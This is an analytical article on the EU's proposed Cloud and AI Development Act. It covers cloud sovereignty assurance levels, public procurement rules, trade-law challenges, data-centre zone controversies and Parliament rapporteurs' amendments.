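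A public body could depart from the rule in exceptional and justified cases. It would have to show that no recognised service or reasonable alternative could meet its needs, that a similar tender in the previous year had attracted no suitable bids, or that compliance would be disproportionately expensive. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, the Belgian law firm Eubelius expects competitors to challenge contracts awarded under these exceptions.

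**EU added value.** When public bodies compare eligible bids for "innovative" cloud services or AI systems, Article 32 would also require them to give points for a bidder's contribution to a European cloud and AI ecosystem. They would consider whether the bidder uses software and hardware designed or made in the EU, builds on EU-funded research, and makes supply more secure through its innovation. Eubelius notes that this would apply regardless of the contract's value.

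The criterion must be "ancillary and not decisive", and recital 67 suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120. The proposal does not define "innovative", so a buyer of routine services could probably leave the criterion out. The criterion is much closer to the award criteria that Parliament asked for than to Knafo's plan to reserve contracts for European companies.

Under Article 31, private operators in critical sectors such as energy, transport, banking and health could carry out similar assessments voluntarily. According to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026), the Commission could later require some of them to assess their dependence and reduce the risks. That power could eventually extend the rules well beyond the public sector, which would increase their effect on European providers' market share.

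**Shared services and joint purchasing.** Public bodies could lend each other spare capacity through a voluntary EuroCloud Federation, charging no more than their costs. The Commission could also buy cloud services, software and AI systems for national authorities, once at least two member states had signed an agreement with it. Governments would have to aim to award at least 25% of their cloud and AI procurement to innovative small and medium-sized companies. They would also encourage public bodies to use open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse. Those bodies could still weigh its cost, security and functions against the alternatives under Article 41.

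### A worked example: a tax authority buys cloud storage

Suppose a national tax authority wants to move its taxpayers' records to cloud storage.

**The government assesses the risk.** NIS2 covers central government, so the authority is in a listed sector. The government must then decide whether storing tax records contributes to public order. It could reasonably say yes, because the records describe the finances of most adults and companies, a foreign government could use them for pressure or espionage, and a long outage could interrupt tax collection. It would then choose a level using the Commission's methodology and report the result. Another government might decide that the activity falls below the threshold, in which case level 1 would be enough.

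An authority whose records are already with a provider below the required level would plan a move, and Article 29 allows a transition period of up to 12 months. The authority would also have to consider spreading the data over several providers.

**It checks who can bid.** The authority would put the required level in its tender and look up bidders in the public register. Four imaginary bidders show how the choice of level changes the competition:

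| Bidder | Level it has reached | Can win if the required level is |
|---|---|---|
| US-owned provider that has assessed itself | 1 | 1 |
| US-owned provider that has passed an audit of its safeguards | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| European-controlled company using American software | 3 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| European-controlled company with software free of foreign control | 4 | Any level |

At level 1, a US-owned provider could bid for the tax records based on a self-assessment, once a national authority had recognised its service. At level 2, it would need that recognition and an auditor's acceptance of its safeguards. At level 3, the tax authority would have to reject it, however low its price, unless the Commission had approved the United States under Article 18.

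Ordinary storage is probably not "innovative", so the authority could score bids for it on price and normal quality criteria. If the authority were buying something new, such as storage with AI tools for detecting fraud, it would also have to score EU added value.

Suppose a buyer gives the added-value criterion the full 15 points out of 120. The US-owned bidder gets 88 of the other 105 points and 2 for added value, for a total of 90. The European bidder gets 80 of the other points and 13 for added value, and wins with 93. The added-value points change the result, although Article 32 forbids them to be decisive. The Commission presumably means that they should not dominate the scoring, since any criterion that carries points can settle a close contest, but the losing bidder could argue for a different reading.

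If a tender failed because no suitable bidder had the required level, the authority would have to justify using one of the exceptions in Article 30 before signing with an unrecognised provider. It could expect a challenge from any recognised provider that thought it could have done the job.

The example also shows two gaps in the drafting. First, governments would assign levels to activities, but Article 30 applies the purchasing rule to authorities whose activities meet the threshold, so it is unclear whether a tax authority that needed level 2 for its records could still use a level 1 service for its public website. Second, Article 30 allows such an authority to buy at "level 2, 3 or 4" without tying its choice to the level in the risk assessment. Recital 64 makes clear that the Commission means the appropriate level, but a recital cannot create that obligation.

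### The legal basis and the Commission's later powers

The European Commission bases the proposal's data-centre and sovereignty measures on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules so that the single market works. It bases the leadership initiatives on Article 173(3), which allows the EU to strengthen industry but not to harmonise national laws. The Commission argues that different national permit systems and definitions of sovereignty make it harder for providers to work across borders.

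A large part of the detail would come later, in two kinds of Commission act. Delegated acts change or add to non-essential parts of a law. The Commission could use them to:

- revise the grand challenges;
- amend the criteria for the four assurance levels and the evidence that auditors need;
- set rules for audits;
- require risk measures from private companies in critical sectors.

Parliament or the Council could stop a delegated act within two months, or within five if either extended the period. Under the treaty, stopping the act would take a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council.

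Implementing acts settle how a law works in practice. The Commission would use them to approve countries for level 3, set the method for the risk assessments and override a member state's choice of level. A committee of national representatives would vote on these acts, and Parliament would have no veto.

The Commission's power over the assurance levels is unusually important because Annex II of CADA would settle the old EUCS dispute over foreign-owned providers. The Commission would have to review the annex at least every 18 months and could amend it. A minority of governments could not block an amendment in the Council, even if it had been large enough to block the original law.

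Article 47 would require a first review of the whole regulation four years after it enters into force, although the explanatory memorandum gives the period as five years. The text has other drafting errors, including two articles numbered 44 and references in the annexes to Article 19 that should be to Article 18.

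## Who objects to the proposal, and on what grounds?

American technology companies object that the proposal would shut foreign cloud providers out of public contracts, while some researchers object because they think it would leave most of those contracts open to foreign providers. Community and environmental groups are mainly worried about the data centres, which the Commission and the technology companies both want built faster.

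### Shutting out foreign providers

CCIA Europe is the Brussels office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology firms. Its members have long included Amazon and Google, which could lose business under the Act. On the day the proposal came out, CCIA Europe called on lawmakers to abandon it, in the press release *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026).

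CCIA mainly objects that the Commission would judge providers by their headquarters and corporate structure instead of the security of their services. It argues that this would leave public bodies with fewer products to choose from and give less competitive companies "an artificially reserved share of demand". CCIA wants "verifiable technical security criteria" in place of rules about origin.

It also claims that no international provider could satisfy the framework. That is roughly true of levels 3 and 4, but foreign-owned providers could qualify for levels 1 and 2. Propp (2026) reports in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* that the Commission estimates about 70% of public contracts would fall under level 1, 20% under level 2, less than 10% under level 3 and roughly 1%, mainly in defence, under level 4. On those figures, foreign-owned companies could compete for about nine contracts in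 ten. Propp is a former legal counsellor at the US mission to the EU and advises companies on transatlantic digital policy.

However, the lower levels may be harder to reach than the estimates suggest. Level 1 excludes providers whose home country requires them to report software flaws to its authorities before anyone has exploited them, and Propp thinks this may conflict with US law on cyber incidents. At level 2, an American company would have to show that its government could not access customers' data, although the CLOUD Act in principle obliges the company to hand data over. If auditors apply these criteria strictly, CCIA's view will be more accurate than the Commission's percentages suggest.

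CCIA's second argument is that the Act would split the single market "in 27 different ways", because each government would decide which activities need which level. But the European Commission points out in recital 47 that some governments already have or are writing their own definitions of a sovereign service, so the market is already splitting. The Commission could also overrule national assessments that it found inadequate, as Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) notes.

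A provider would need recognition only once for the whole EU, which is simpler than seeking a certificate in each country. But one government could still require level 1 for tax records while another required level 3. The law firm Jones Day sees three choices for American and Asian providers: set up fully separate EU subsidiaries, invest in sovereign versions of their services, or give up the most sensitive contracts. A separate subsidiary would not qualify for level 3 if its foreign parent still controlled it.

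CCIA has a stronger argument about Article 18, under which the Commission could approve a foreign country for level 3. It argues that no major technology-producing nation meets the conditions, "including the European Union itself". Propp gives some evidence for this. Belgium, Denmark, France, Ireland and Spain can compel companies to produce evidence stored abroad, and EU sanctions have at least once led an American cloud company to suspend a customer outside the EU.

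A company's ownership is an imperfect guide to whose orders it has to obey. European public bodies arguably have less to fear from European law, which already binds them and which they can challenge in European courts, than from a foreign government's orders. But European providers can receive foreign orders too. Canadian prosecutors have ordered OVHcloud, a French provider, to supply data, and the company publicly acknowledges that it complies with the CLOUD Act and similar foreign laws. Propp thinks that even European companies with business in the United States could fail to meet the criteria.

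The exceptions in Article 30 could soften the exclusion. France's data-protection authority and courts concluded in 2023 that only Microsoft had the technical capacity to run the Health Data Hub, which stores French residents' health records. A buyer in that position could use the exception for cases with no reasonable alternative. France has since decided to move the hub to a French provider, so the exception may matter less as European services improve.

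The US government has said little in public about CADA. Propp reported in June that American cloud companies had taken their concerns privately to the Commerce Department, which had "quietly begun engaging" with its European counterparts. Trade associations from the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia had also written to EU governments asking them to revise the proposal. Propp tentatively thought the proposal might not cause a trade dispute, partly because the Trump administration had not retaliated against earlier EU technology laws.

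In July, 25 US lawmakers urged President Trump to act against EU technology rules, including by opening trade investigations (Foo, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*, 2026). The same month, Trump announced an investigation of EU trade practices (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). His complaint was about fines on American technology companies, not the Cloud and AI Development Act, but excluding the same companies from public contracts would give the US government another grievance.

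### Do the EU's trade commitments allow it?

Microsoft argued during the 2025 consultation that favouring European companies would breach the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, whose members include the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. Article IV forbids a government to treat a locally established supplier worse than another because it is foreign-owned. The ban covers only the contracts each party has agreed to open up, and only above a minimum value.

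For those contracts, level 3 looks like the kind of rule Article IV forbids. Amazon's Irish subsidiary could lose a contract to a European company purely because of who owns it. The EU would therefore have to rely on the public-order exception that the Commission invokes in recital 64. To qualify, a measure must be necessary and must not be arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

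The EU can cite US sanctions on International Criminal Court officials as evidence that the risk is real. The rules also look proportionate because they leave most contracts open.

A challenger would probably start by asking why level 3 must ban foreign ownership if, at level 2, an auditor can certify that a foreign-owned provider's safeguards stop its government from seeing data or switching off a service. The EU would have to argue that even a small remaining risk is too much for the most sensitive activities. The challenger could also cite the Commission's goal of doubling European providers' market share as evidence that the real aim is to help European industry. Propp reports that OVHcloud estimates it needs 15% of Europe's public-sector procurement "walled off from foreign competition" to reach a competitive scale.

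Level 4 is easier to defend, because the agreement has a separate exception for purchases indispensable to national security or defence.

The points for "EU added value" in Article 32 are probably the most open to challenge under the agreement. Public bodies would have to award them when buying innovative services, whether or not public order was at stake, so the exception in recital 64 fits them badly. The agreement also bans "offsets", which are conditions that encourage local development, such as the use of domestic content. Extra points for hardware made in the EU closely resemble an offset. The Commission has kept the weight of these points low, but the agreement does not exempt small offsets.

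The assurance levels are therefore legally defensible if governments reserve levels 3 and 4 for cases where they can show a serious risk. Wider use would weaken the EU's legal position, which is a problem for critics who want the proposal to go further.

### Leaving most contracts as they are

Warso and Irion (2026) conclude in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the Act is more likely to "preserve the status quo" than to help build an open-source and interoperable European alternative. They examine Title IV, which contains the assurance levels and purchasing rules. Zuzanna Warso works at Open Future, a think tank that campaigns for public digital infrastructure and open-source software, and Kristina Irion is an associate professor of information law at the University of Amsterdam.

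Their first criticism is that the Commission describes reliance on foreign providers as a sovereignty problem but treats it as an information-security problem. An information-security assessment considers the risks of one activity at a time, such as data theft or service failure. Dependence is partly a matter of how many activities rely on the same provider. A thousand town halls could each correctly judge their own cloud contract to be low-risk even if they all used Microsoft.

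Article 29 largely supports this. Its criteria all concern the data and services used for a particular activity. In recital 50, the Commission lists broader dangers, including lock-in, economic coercion and monopoly pricing, but a government could comply with Article 29 without checking what share of its cloud spending went to one company.

The criticism is less justified for the rest of Title IV. The EU added-value points, the joint purchasing, the target for small companies and the open-source measures all concern the market more than the security of a particular service. These measures are much weaker than the assurance levels. For example, public bodies would only have to consider using several providers and to encourage open source. Warso and Irion want to make multiple providers the default and to replace the duty to encourage open source with an "open source first" rule.

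They also object to the "public order" threshold, which governments would apply before choosing between levels 2, 3 and 4. They calculate that about 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1 and never go through the assessment in Article 29(2). This matches the Commission's estimate, but the articles don't fix that share. Law firms give different impressions of how much "public order" covers. Wilson Sonsini puts event management, tourism campaigns and "general administration" outside it, while Eubelius gives law enforcement, transport and health as examples of what could fall inside. Since NIS2 covers public administration, a government would have some basis for classifying much of its administration at level 2.

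Warso and Irion warn that the framework could act as a ceiling on sovereignty requirements. They may well be right in practice, even though the Commission calls level 1 a minimum. A city that demanded level 3 for its tourism website would be excluding American bidders without a public-order reason, and those bidders could challenge the tender. A cautious purchasing officer would therefore ask for level 1.

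The two researchers recommend removing the threshold or, failing that, defining public order broadly. They also want to allow higher levels for other activities. Any of these changes would move more contracts to European providers but make the WTO exception harder to use, because it also depends on public order. The narrow threshold they criticise is also the EU's best legal defence against CCIA's complaint.

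The Commission also argues, in recital 66, that private companies in regulated industries tend to copy what public authorities require, so the effects would spread beyond government. But if most public bodies buy at level 1, private companies will mostly copy level 1, which an American-owned provider could reach by assessing itself. By the Commission's estimates, only about a tenth of public contracts would need level 3 or 4, less than the 15% that OVHcloud says it needs. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since a tenth of contracts could be worth more or less than a tenth of spending.

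Warso and Irion identify several gaps at the upper levels too:

- Level 2 leaves room for "sovereign cloud" services run with the large American providers.
- The criteria limit foreign use of data generated by the service for training AI. They do not explicitly extend this to all customer data, or restrict a provider's own use of that data inside the EU.
- The assessment leaves out hardware, although software and hardware dependencies are closely connected.
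- The Commission, instead of a board of independent national regulators, would keep decisions consistent across the EU, and foreign governments could put pressure on it.

They are especially worried about Article 18, because the Commission could approve a country for level 3 after Parliament and the Council have adopted the Act. CCIA objects to the same article for the opposite reason. Both could be right, since the conditions are strict as written but the Commission would decide whether a country met them. During a trade dispute, the US government could press hard for approval. Warso and Irion would require a public consultation and a published assessment of how the country met each condition, which would at least make it harder for the Commission to present a political decision as a legal one.

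### What supporters want to refine

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, welcomes the proposal as an important step for competitiveness and technological sovereignty. Its members include German companies and the German subsidiaries of American companies, so it has reason to seek a compromise.

Bitkom wants the four levels to reflect the sensitivity of each use, with criteria that are "objective, transparent and verifiable". It also wants the EU to stay open to trusted partners "without diluting the framework". Most governments could probably agree to that wording, because it leaves open whether an American company could be a trusted partner at level 3. Bitkom supports matching protection to the risk of each use, but Warso and Irion think this approach leaves the underlying dependence in place.

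Jones Day expects the purchasing rules to benefit European cloud providers and open-source companies, so supporters have a commercial interest in the outcome, as CCIA's members do.

### Data centres, homes and the power grid

CCIA Europe supports the Commission's ambition to triple data-centre capacity, which its policy manager, Mitchell Rutledge, called "the right one". *Ireland is Helping Shape a Data Center Boom* (Wade, 2026), an opinion piece sympathetic to the protesters, reports that thousands of people marched through Dublin against more data centres in early November 2026. They demanded a moratorium on large new data-centre projects and an end to the concentration of power in Big Tech companies. Thousands more joined protests in cities including Helsinki, Amsterdam, Paris and Zaragoza, as part of the StopDirtyDatacentres.eu campaign.

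Tech Policy Press' *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll* reports that Microsoft and Amazon lobbied publicly for faster planning permission, citing the Spanish region of Aragón and its "one-stop shop" for environmental paperwork as a model. Microsoft also met an EU official to discuss permits and asked for "capping deadlines".

The proposal contains much of what the companies had asked for, including a single information point and a 12-month limit on permits. Wade also cites an analysis of companies' lobbying meetings with the Commission by SOMO, an Amsterdam research group that seeks restrictions on corporate power. It found that Big Tech had quickly turned to EU data-centre policy, including CADA. None of this proves that the companies got the measures into the text. The Commission had already proposed similar permit rules for factories, and it says it held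 over 100 meetings on CADA with a range of groups, including civil society.

SOMO argues in *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* that acceleration zones would mostly help American companies. It looked at five firms that build data centres and rent out space in them, each with at least five upcoming projects in Europe. Three are headquartered in the United States, and BlackRock, an American asset manager, is a leading shareholder in three of the five.

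Equinix, one of the five, replied that funds such as BlackRock's hold shares for millions of savers and do not run the company. That is a fair point, and SOMO's ownership data have other weaknesses. For instance, SOMO calls the French company DATA4 "fully owned" by Brookfield but puts Brookfield's stake at 19%, with all the voting rights.

SOMO's evidence about customers is stronger. It cites a McKinsey projection that Big Tech will account for 65% of European data-centre demand by 2028. The Commission acknowledged in its reply to SOMO (2026) that large providers often lease new capacity, and said this was why Article 11 requires fair terms and bans speculative reservations. But that ban would not apply to a long lease on space that Amazon uses.

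Amsterdam asked data-centre companies to reserve some space for Dutch and European customers, but Equinix refused, saying that it serves all customers regardless of nationality. SOMO wants to make such reservations a condition of a licence. In an acceleration zone, that condition might conflict with the duty in Article 11 to allocate resources on non-discriminatory terms.

SOMO also doubts that Europe has a shortage of data centre capacity. It cites research by the Dutch think tank Leitmotiv, which found that data centres in the Netherlands use about a third of the grid capacity they have reserved. Digital Realty, another of the five companies, reports average occupancy of 69% in its EU facilities, with some as low as 6.1%.

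Empty data centre space in one city does not rule out a shortage in another, and a new data centre can take years to fill. But the Commission conceded in its reply that evidence on how fully operators use their data centres "remains more incomplete". It said Article 15 would provide for monitoring in future, which means it is asking lawmakers to approve faster construction before it has that information.

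SOMO claims that the zones would bypass environmental assessments and public consultation. This is an overstatement, because Article 13 would have governments assess the whole zone in advance. But residents would probably have their main chance to comment before they knew which data centres were coming or how much water and power the centres would use. Governments would use common EU indicators when they set sustainability requirements for a zone, but recital 39 gives no limit for water or power use.

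On household bills, the Commission told SOMO that its impact assessment "does not conclude" that the zones would raise electricity prices. The Commission had not estimated the effect because it lacked sufficiently verifiable data, and it is relying on better grid planning to limit any increase.

Residents may also struggle to find out what a particular site consumes. Schmidt and Joyner's *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (2026) reports that lobbying by Microsoft and by DigitalEurope, which represents Amazon, Google and Meta among others, led to a clause that keeps individual data centres' environmental figures confidential. The Commission denied copying the lobbyists' wording, according to The Star's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026), and had said it would publish the data in aggregated form. EU-wide totals would be of little use to someone living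 next to a proposed site.

SOMO reported that most of the public authorities, campaign groups and citizens who answered the Commission's consultation opposed the zones. The Commission replied, correctly, that a consultation is not an opinion poll. On 1 December 2026, People vs Big Tech, a coalition of more than 170 civil society organisations that campaigns on regulating technology companies, published the results of a poll it had commissioned from YouGov.

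YouGov surveyed between 1,002 and 1,123 adults in each of France, Germany, Spain, Italy, Poland and Ireland from 11 to 18 November, and 2,366 in the United Kingdom on 11 and 12 November. Palstra (2026), in *Homes first, data centres last*, gives the lowest and highest national results:

| View | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres should come last for grid connections, after homes and local industry | 74% | 88% |
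| Homes should come first | 65% | 81% |
| Protecting families from higher electricity bills is important when allowing new data centres | 82% | 95% |
| AI and tech companies should pay any extra household energy costs | 54% | 86% |
| Decision-makers should enforce strict environmental limits | 69% | 91% |
| Local communities should get a vote on whether data centres are built | 74% | 87% |
| There should be limits on Big Tech companies owning data centres | 60% | 80% |

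The first two rows cover only people who ranked all three options. No more than 7% in any country put data centres first.

YouGov also asked about plans to triple data centres. Opponents outnumbered supporters in every country surveyed except Germany, where opinion was evenly split. Opposition reached 68% in Ireland, 64% in the UK and 55% in France. YouGov asked the British respondents about their own government's plans, so their answers don't measure opinion of CADA.

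The samples are large enough to take seriously, but some questions were likely to produce the answers the coalition wanted. Few people would rank a data centre above their own home for electricity or call their family's bills unimportant. Palstra also describes the EU's plan as tripling the number of data centres, but the Commission wants to triple their capacity, which developers could achieve with fewer, larger sites.

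The results on local votes and on ownership are more useful to lawmakers, because the Commission's text includes neither a local vote nor an ownership limit in the zones. They do not show that people reject digital sovereignty. *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'* (Cattan, 2026) cites an earlier FocalData poll in which many Europeans wanted digital sovereignty and trusted domestic companies more.

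## What do Parliament's two rapporteurs want to change?

Parliament's two rapporteurs would keep the main parts of the Commission's proposal but add more conditions. According to Cattan, who supports the changes, their draft report would make the AI centres promote AI only where it suits the user, and would give the public a say before governments designate data-centre zones. It would also tighten the sovereignty rules and extend some of them to private companies in critical sectors, which will probably be the hardest change to pass.

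The draft report is the work of two members, and Parliament has not adopted it. It was public by 11 November 2026, when Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) summarized its aims as more control over essential technologies and a European industry that can compete globally. The Spanish version, Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026), attributes the report to Parliament as a whole. Cattan does the same in places and does not name the two members.

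The draft's reference number, CJ18-PR-797430, starts with CJ, which Parliament uses when committees share responsibility for a file. Under this joint procedure, the rapporteurs write a single draft and the committees vote on it together. Parliament numbers amendments in the order of the text they change, and amendment 80 already applies to Article 5, so there must be many more than 80 in total.

The political groups have also chosen shadow rapporteurs, the members who negotiate with the rapporteurs. Magenta (2026) reported in July that the Socialists and Democrats had appointed Nicola Zingaretti, who leads the Italian Democratic Party's members in Parliament. He is a shadow rapporteur and did not write the draft, although the article is titled *Zingaretti appointed S&D rapporteur on the European regulation on cloud computing*.

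### From "AI first" to AI that suits the user

Article 5 of the Commission's proposal would have the new AI centres "accelerate the broad adoption of cloud and AI technologies", especially among smaller companies and public bodies, in line with the "AI first" principle. Amendment 80 would remove that principle from the article and have the centres promote adoption "where AI is demonstrably suitable, secure and proportionate to the needs of the user".

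Suppose a small town asks its regional centre whether a chatbot could answer residents' questions about planning permission. Under the Commission's wording, the centre's adviser would assume that AI is worth considering and help the town find a use for it. Under the amendment, the adviser would first need some evidence that the chatbot gave correct answers and kept residents' data safe. The adviser would also have to ask whether a better search page would be enough.

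The practical effect would be modest, because Article 5 governs only what the centres promote. The town could ignore the advice and get the chatbot anyway. The effect would also depend on how each centre interpreted "demonstrably". The wording that Cattan quotes sets no standard of proof, so one centre could accept a supplier's brochure while another insisted on a trial.

The rapporteurs would keep "AI first" in Article 7, which sets out the contents of national cloud and AI strategies. Governments would therefore set their adoption goals in line with a principle that their own AI centres no longer had to follow. The rapporteurs would also delete the principle from the corresponding recital. If that is recital 32, which explains what "AI first" means, the Act would still refer governments to the principle but no longer explain it.

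Another addition to Article 7 covers verified grid capacity, expected power demand, local water supplies, and consistency with national energy and climate plans. Cattan reads this as a list of things to weigh against "AI first". That makes sense for a strategy's data-centre goals, since a region short of water may be a bad place for a large new site. It is less clear how the list would apply to AI adoption. A tax office in Dublin can use an AI system that runs in Finland, so Dublin's water supply has little bearing on whether it should.

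Cattan also objects to the phrase's origin. In 2016, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that the world would move from "mobile first" to "AI first", and Cattan thinks the Commission has fallen into a trap set by Big Tech. The shared slogan is weak evidence of that, because the Commission's version only asks organisations to consider AI. A better argument for the amendment is that public money should go to promoting AI where it works.

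### Data-centre zones

The changes to the data-centre rules respond to some complaints from residents and campaigners. The rapporteurs say they aim to balance "the urgency of building capacity and the need for public acceptance and sustainability".

| Subject | Commission's text | Rapporteurs' changes, according to Cattan |
|---|---|---|
| **Choosing a zone** | Governments consider the grid, network connections, uses for waste heat and environmental impact | The public takes part before a government designates the zone |
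| **Local benefits** | A contribution to the local economy can help a data centre qualify as a strategic project | Host communities share in the benefits |
| **Environmental information** | Governments use common EU indicators when they set sustainability requirements | More transparency about the environmental effects of expansion |
| **Access to sites** | Fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms for all companies | European companies get effective access to land and infrastructure |

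Early participation would let residents argue against a zone while the government could still choose another place. But nobody may know at that stage which companies will build there or how much water and power they will need. To let residents comment on those details too, the government would have to consult them again about individual projects, which would use up some of the time that the zones are meant to save.

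The Commission would give governments six months from the Act's entry into force to designate their first zones. That leaves little time to choose sites and hold a serious consultation, so the rapporteurs would need to extend the deadline or rely on governments to start early. Participation would also give residents less power than the local vote that most people in YouGov's November poll wanted, because a government can hear objections and still designate the zone.

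Sharing benefits with host communities could mean, for example, piping a data centre's waste heat into nearby homes or paying into a local fund. Heat reuse would need to be settled before construction because it depends on the site's design. A fund would be easier to add later, but it wouldn't reduce noise or water use.

The disclosure rules will be useful to residents only if they cover individual sites. An existing EU clause keeps each data centre's environmental figures confidential and allows the Commission to publish totals. If the rapporteurs want residents to know how much water a nearby data centre uses, they will have to make clear that the new rule overrides that clause.

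The promise of access for European companies may conflict with Article 11 of the Commission's proposal, which requires non-discriminatory terms. A government could probably help smaller European firms by dividing a zone into smaller plots or stopping one company from taking all the power. Reserving plots for European-owned companies would be much harder to reconcile with the article. Neither measure would stop an American company from owning data centres in the zone.

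### The telecoms operators' alternative

Connect Europe, the association of large European telecoms operators, also worries that the zones would strengthen companies that already dominate the market. It argues that a few large firms can mobilise money and other resources in a way that smaller rivals cannot (Connect Europe, 2026). SOMO reached much the same conclusion.

The association wants every data-centre project in the EU, whether or not it is in a zone, to get faster permits through simpler procedures, a single contact point and predictable deadlines. It warns that the Commission's approach would otherwise create a "two-speed deployment framework".

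This would remove some of the unfairness, but also much of the reason for having zones. Permits in a zone can be quick because the government has already assessed the area and issued a baseline permit. Elsewhere, that work would still have to be done after the developer applied, so matching the zones' speed would require more staff or less scrutiny. Developers would also have less reason to choose places where the government had checked the electricity supply. The rapporteurs' amendments would instead add checks before building starts.

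Connect Europe also wants the rules to cover "edge nodes", small computing sites close to the people or machines that use them. A factory robot that needs a response within milliseconds may work better with a nearby computer than with a data centre in another country. The association proposes defining "cloud computing infrastructure" to include both edge nodes and data centres. This definition would replace the focus on data centres in the articles on zones and strategic projects.

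Connect Europe asks the EU to direct financial support towards turning local exchanges into edge nodes. Its members would benefit directly, because telecoms companies own many of these exchanges and are converting some of them. Connect Europe also asks for rules that are neutral about technology and location, which is hard to reconcile with its request that edge computing have priority over policies for concentrating capacity in zones.

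Edge nodes could run many AI systems, but training the biggest models would still require large data centres, because it needs thousands of chips working closely together. Connect Europe's request that upgrades of existing data centres qualify for zones and strategic-project status is easier to support. An upgrade can add capacity without taking new land, and judging by SOMO's figures on half-empty data centres, some of the space already exists.

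The association wants ownership to count for more in the selection of strategic projects than the Commission proposes. The selection would take account of a project's contribution to European technological sovereignty, the diversity of providers and "resilient European-controlled cloud and AI capacity". An American-owned data centre might still qualify, but it would be at a disadvantage.

The operators are also concerned about the price of electricity. The rapporteurs' additions to Article 7 deal with whether the grid can supply enough power, but Connect Europe points out that a site with a connection can still be unprofitable if its power is too expensive. It wants the EU to treat affordable low-carbon energy as a priority for competitiveness. Governments would have to decide who paid for that, and any subsidy funded through household bills would make the zones harder to defend to people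 living nearby.

### Stricter sovereignty rules

The rapporteurs want governments to assess sovereignty risks more consistently. This would partly address CCIA Europe's complaint that the Act would divide the single market into 27 versions.

A common approach would not necessarily mean stricter rules. If one government asks for level 1 for its land registry and another asks for level 3, the EU can make them consistent by raising the first or lowering the second. Cattan thinks the amendments create a more robust framework overall. American providers could still welcome a common approach if it required only level 1 or 2 for most activities, because they would know what to build and could sell it in every country.

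The "public order" threshold for the higher levels may matter more than consistency. Warso and Irion want to remove or widen it. Cattan does not mention the rapporteurs proposing either change, and if they have not, most public bodies could keep buying from American providers that have assessed themselves.

**Audits.** The rapporteurs want to strengthen the audit system without putting European companies at a disadvantage. An audit costs a small European provider more per customer than it costs Amazon, so adding requirements could help the large companies whose dominance the Act is meant to reduce. At level 2, however, stricter audits would put American-owned providers at a disadvantage, because a demanding auditor may not accept their safeguards against the US government.

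Cattan credits the amendments with closing "various loopholes" but does not list them. The gap in Article 30 needs attention, and the rapporteurs could close it by requiring public bodies to buy at the level set in the risk assessment. European-controlled companies that reach level 3 with American technology are a harder case, because banning the arrangement would leave buyers with fewer services. The rapporteurs say they also want "openness towards the market", which makes a ban less likely.

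**Open-source software.** The rapporteurs would make public authorities justify choosing closed software, while the Commission would only have governments encourage open-source software. The rapporteurs' change is close to the "open source first" rule that Warso and Irion recommend, though an authority could still buy a closed product for a good reason.

Purchasing officers will take the duty seriously if a losing bidder can challenge their justification in court. If the justification only goes into a file, many of them will probably write the same paragraph every time. The duty also would not guarantee a European supplier, since American cloud companies run open-source programs too. Its main benefit is that a public body can more easily move open-source software to another provider if a service becomes too expensive or a foreign government cuts it off.

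The rapporteurs would also require the Commission to support the maintenance of essential open-source software. This is sensible because software that is free to use still needs people to fix its security flaws. If thousands of public bodies move to the same program, a flaw in it becomes a problem for all of them. But the Act's research and deployment initiatives have no budget of their own, so the money for maintenance would have to come from elsewhere.

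The rapporteurs' changes would only slightly affect the tax authority's purchase of cloud storage for its records. Governments would be less likely to assign different levels to the same kind of records, and the authority would have to explain why if it chose closed software. The US-owned bidder at level 2 might also face a tougher audit.

### Extending the rules to private companies

Under the Commission's text, private operators in critical sectors such as energy and banking would assess their dependence on foreign cloud providers voluntarily, unless the Commission later made assessments compulsory for some of them. The rapporteurs would extend mandatory sovereignty requirements to private critical operators, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*. These requirements would probably apply to companies in the same sectors.

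Cattan says the aim is greater consistency between the public and private sectors. Private and public hospitals hold the same kinds of records, and patients at either would suffer if a foreign government cut off the hospital's cloud service. Cattan sees no good reason to exempt private companies from duties to keep services running or from the higher assurance levels.

There is also a good constitutional case for having the co-legislators decide the matter now, in the Act itself. The Commission's text would leave it to a delegated act, which is meant for non-essential parts of a law, but whether thousands of banks, hospitals and power companies must change how they buy cloud services looks fairly essential.

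Connect Europe welcomes the general direction of the draft report but urges caution on this extension. European telecoms operators sell cloud services, and a new group of customers might have to buy from them. But the operators are also large customers, described by Connect Europe as "among the most intensive and rapidly growing consumers of cloud and AI services", which they use to manage and automate their networks. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive also counts telecoms networks as critical infrastructure, so a broad extension could apply to Connect Europe's own members. In its paper, the association calls for "ambitious but proportionate" sovereignty requirements and warns against duplicating other EU laws.

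The cost would depend mostly on the level required. At Level 1, a bank could stay with an American provider that met the criteria. Level 3 could force the bank to move systems it had spent years building around one company's tools. Other banks would be trying to move at the same time, and European providers might not have enough capacity for them all. Public bodies could use the exceptions in Article 30 when no suitable service existed, and private companies would need something similar.

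A rule that stopped private companies from buying from American-owned cloud providers would raise a different trade-law problem from the one with public contracts. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement covers only what governments buy, so it would not apply to a bank's cloud contract. But the EU has also made commitments under the General Agreement on Trade in Services, so it would have to justify the rule. That agreement has exceptions for public order and security, which would be easier to use for a power grid's control systems than for a bank's marketing database.

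The extension could do more than any other amendment to raise European providers' market share, because the Commission's purchasing rules apply only to the public sector. It would also give American companies and their government a much stronger reason to oppose the Act. The rapporteurs could limit both effects by applying the higher levels only to the systems that keep an essential service running.

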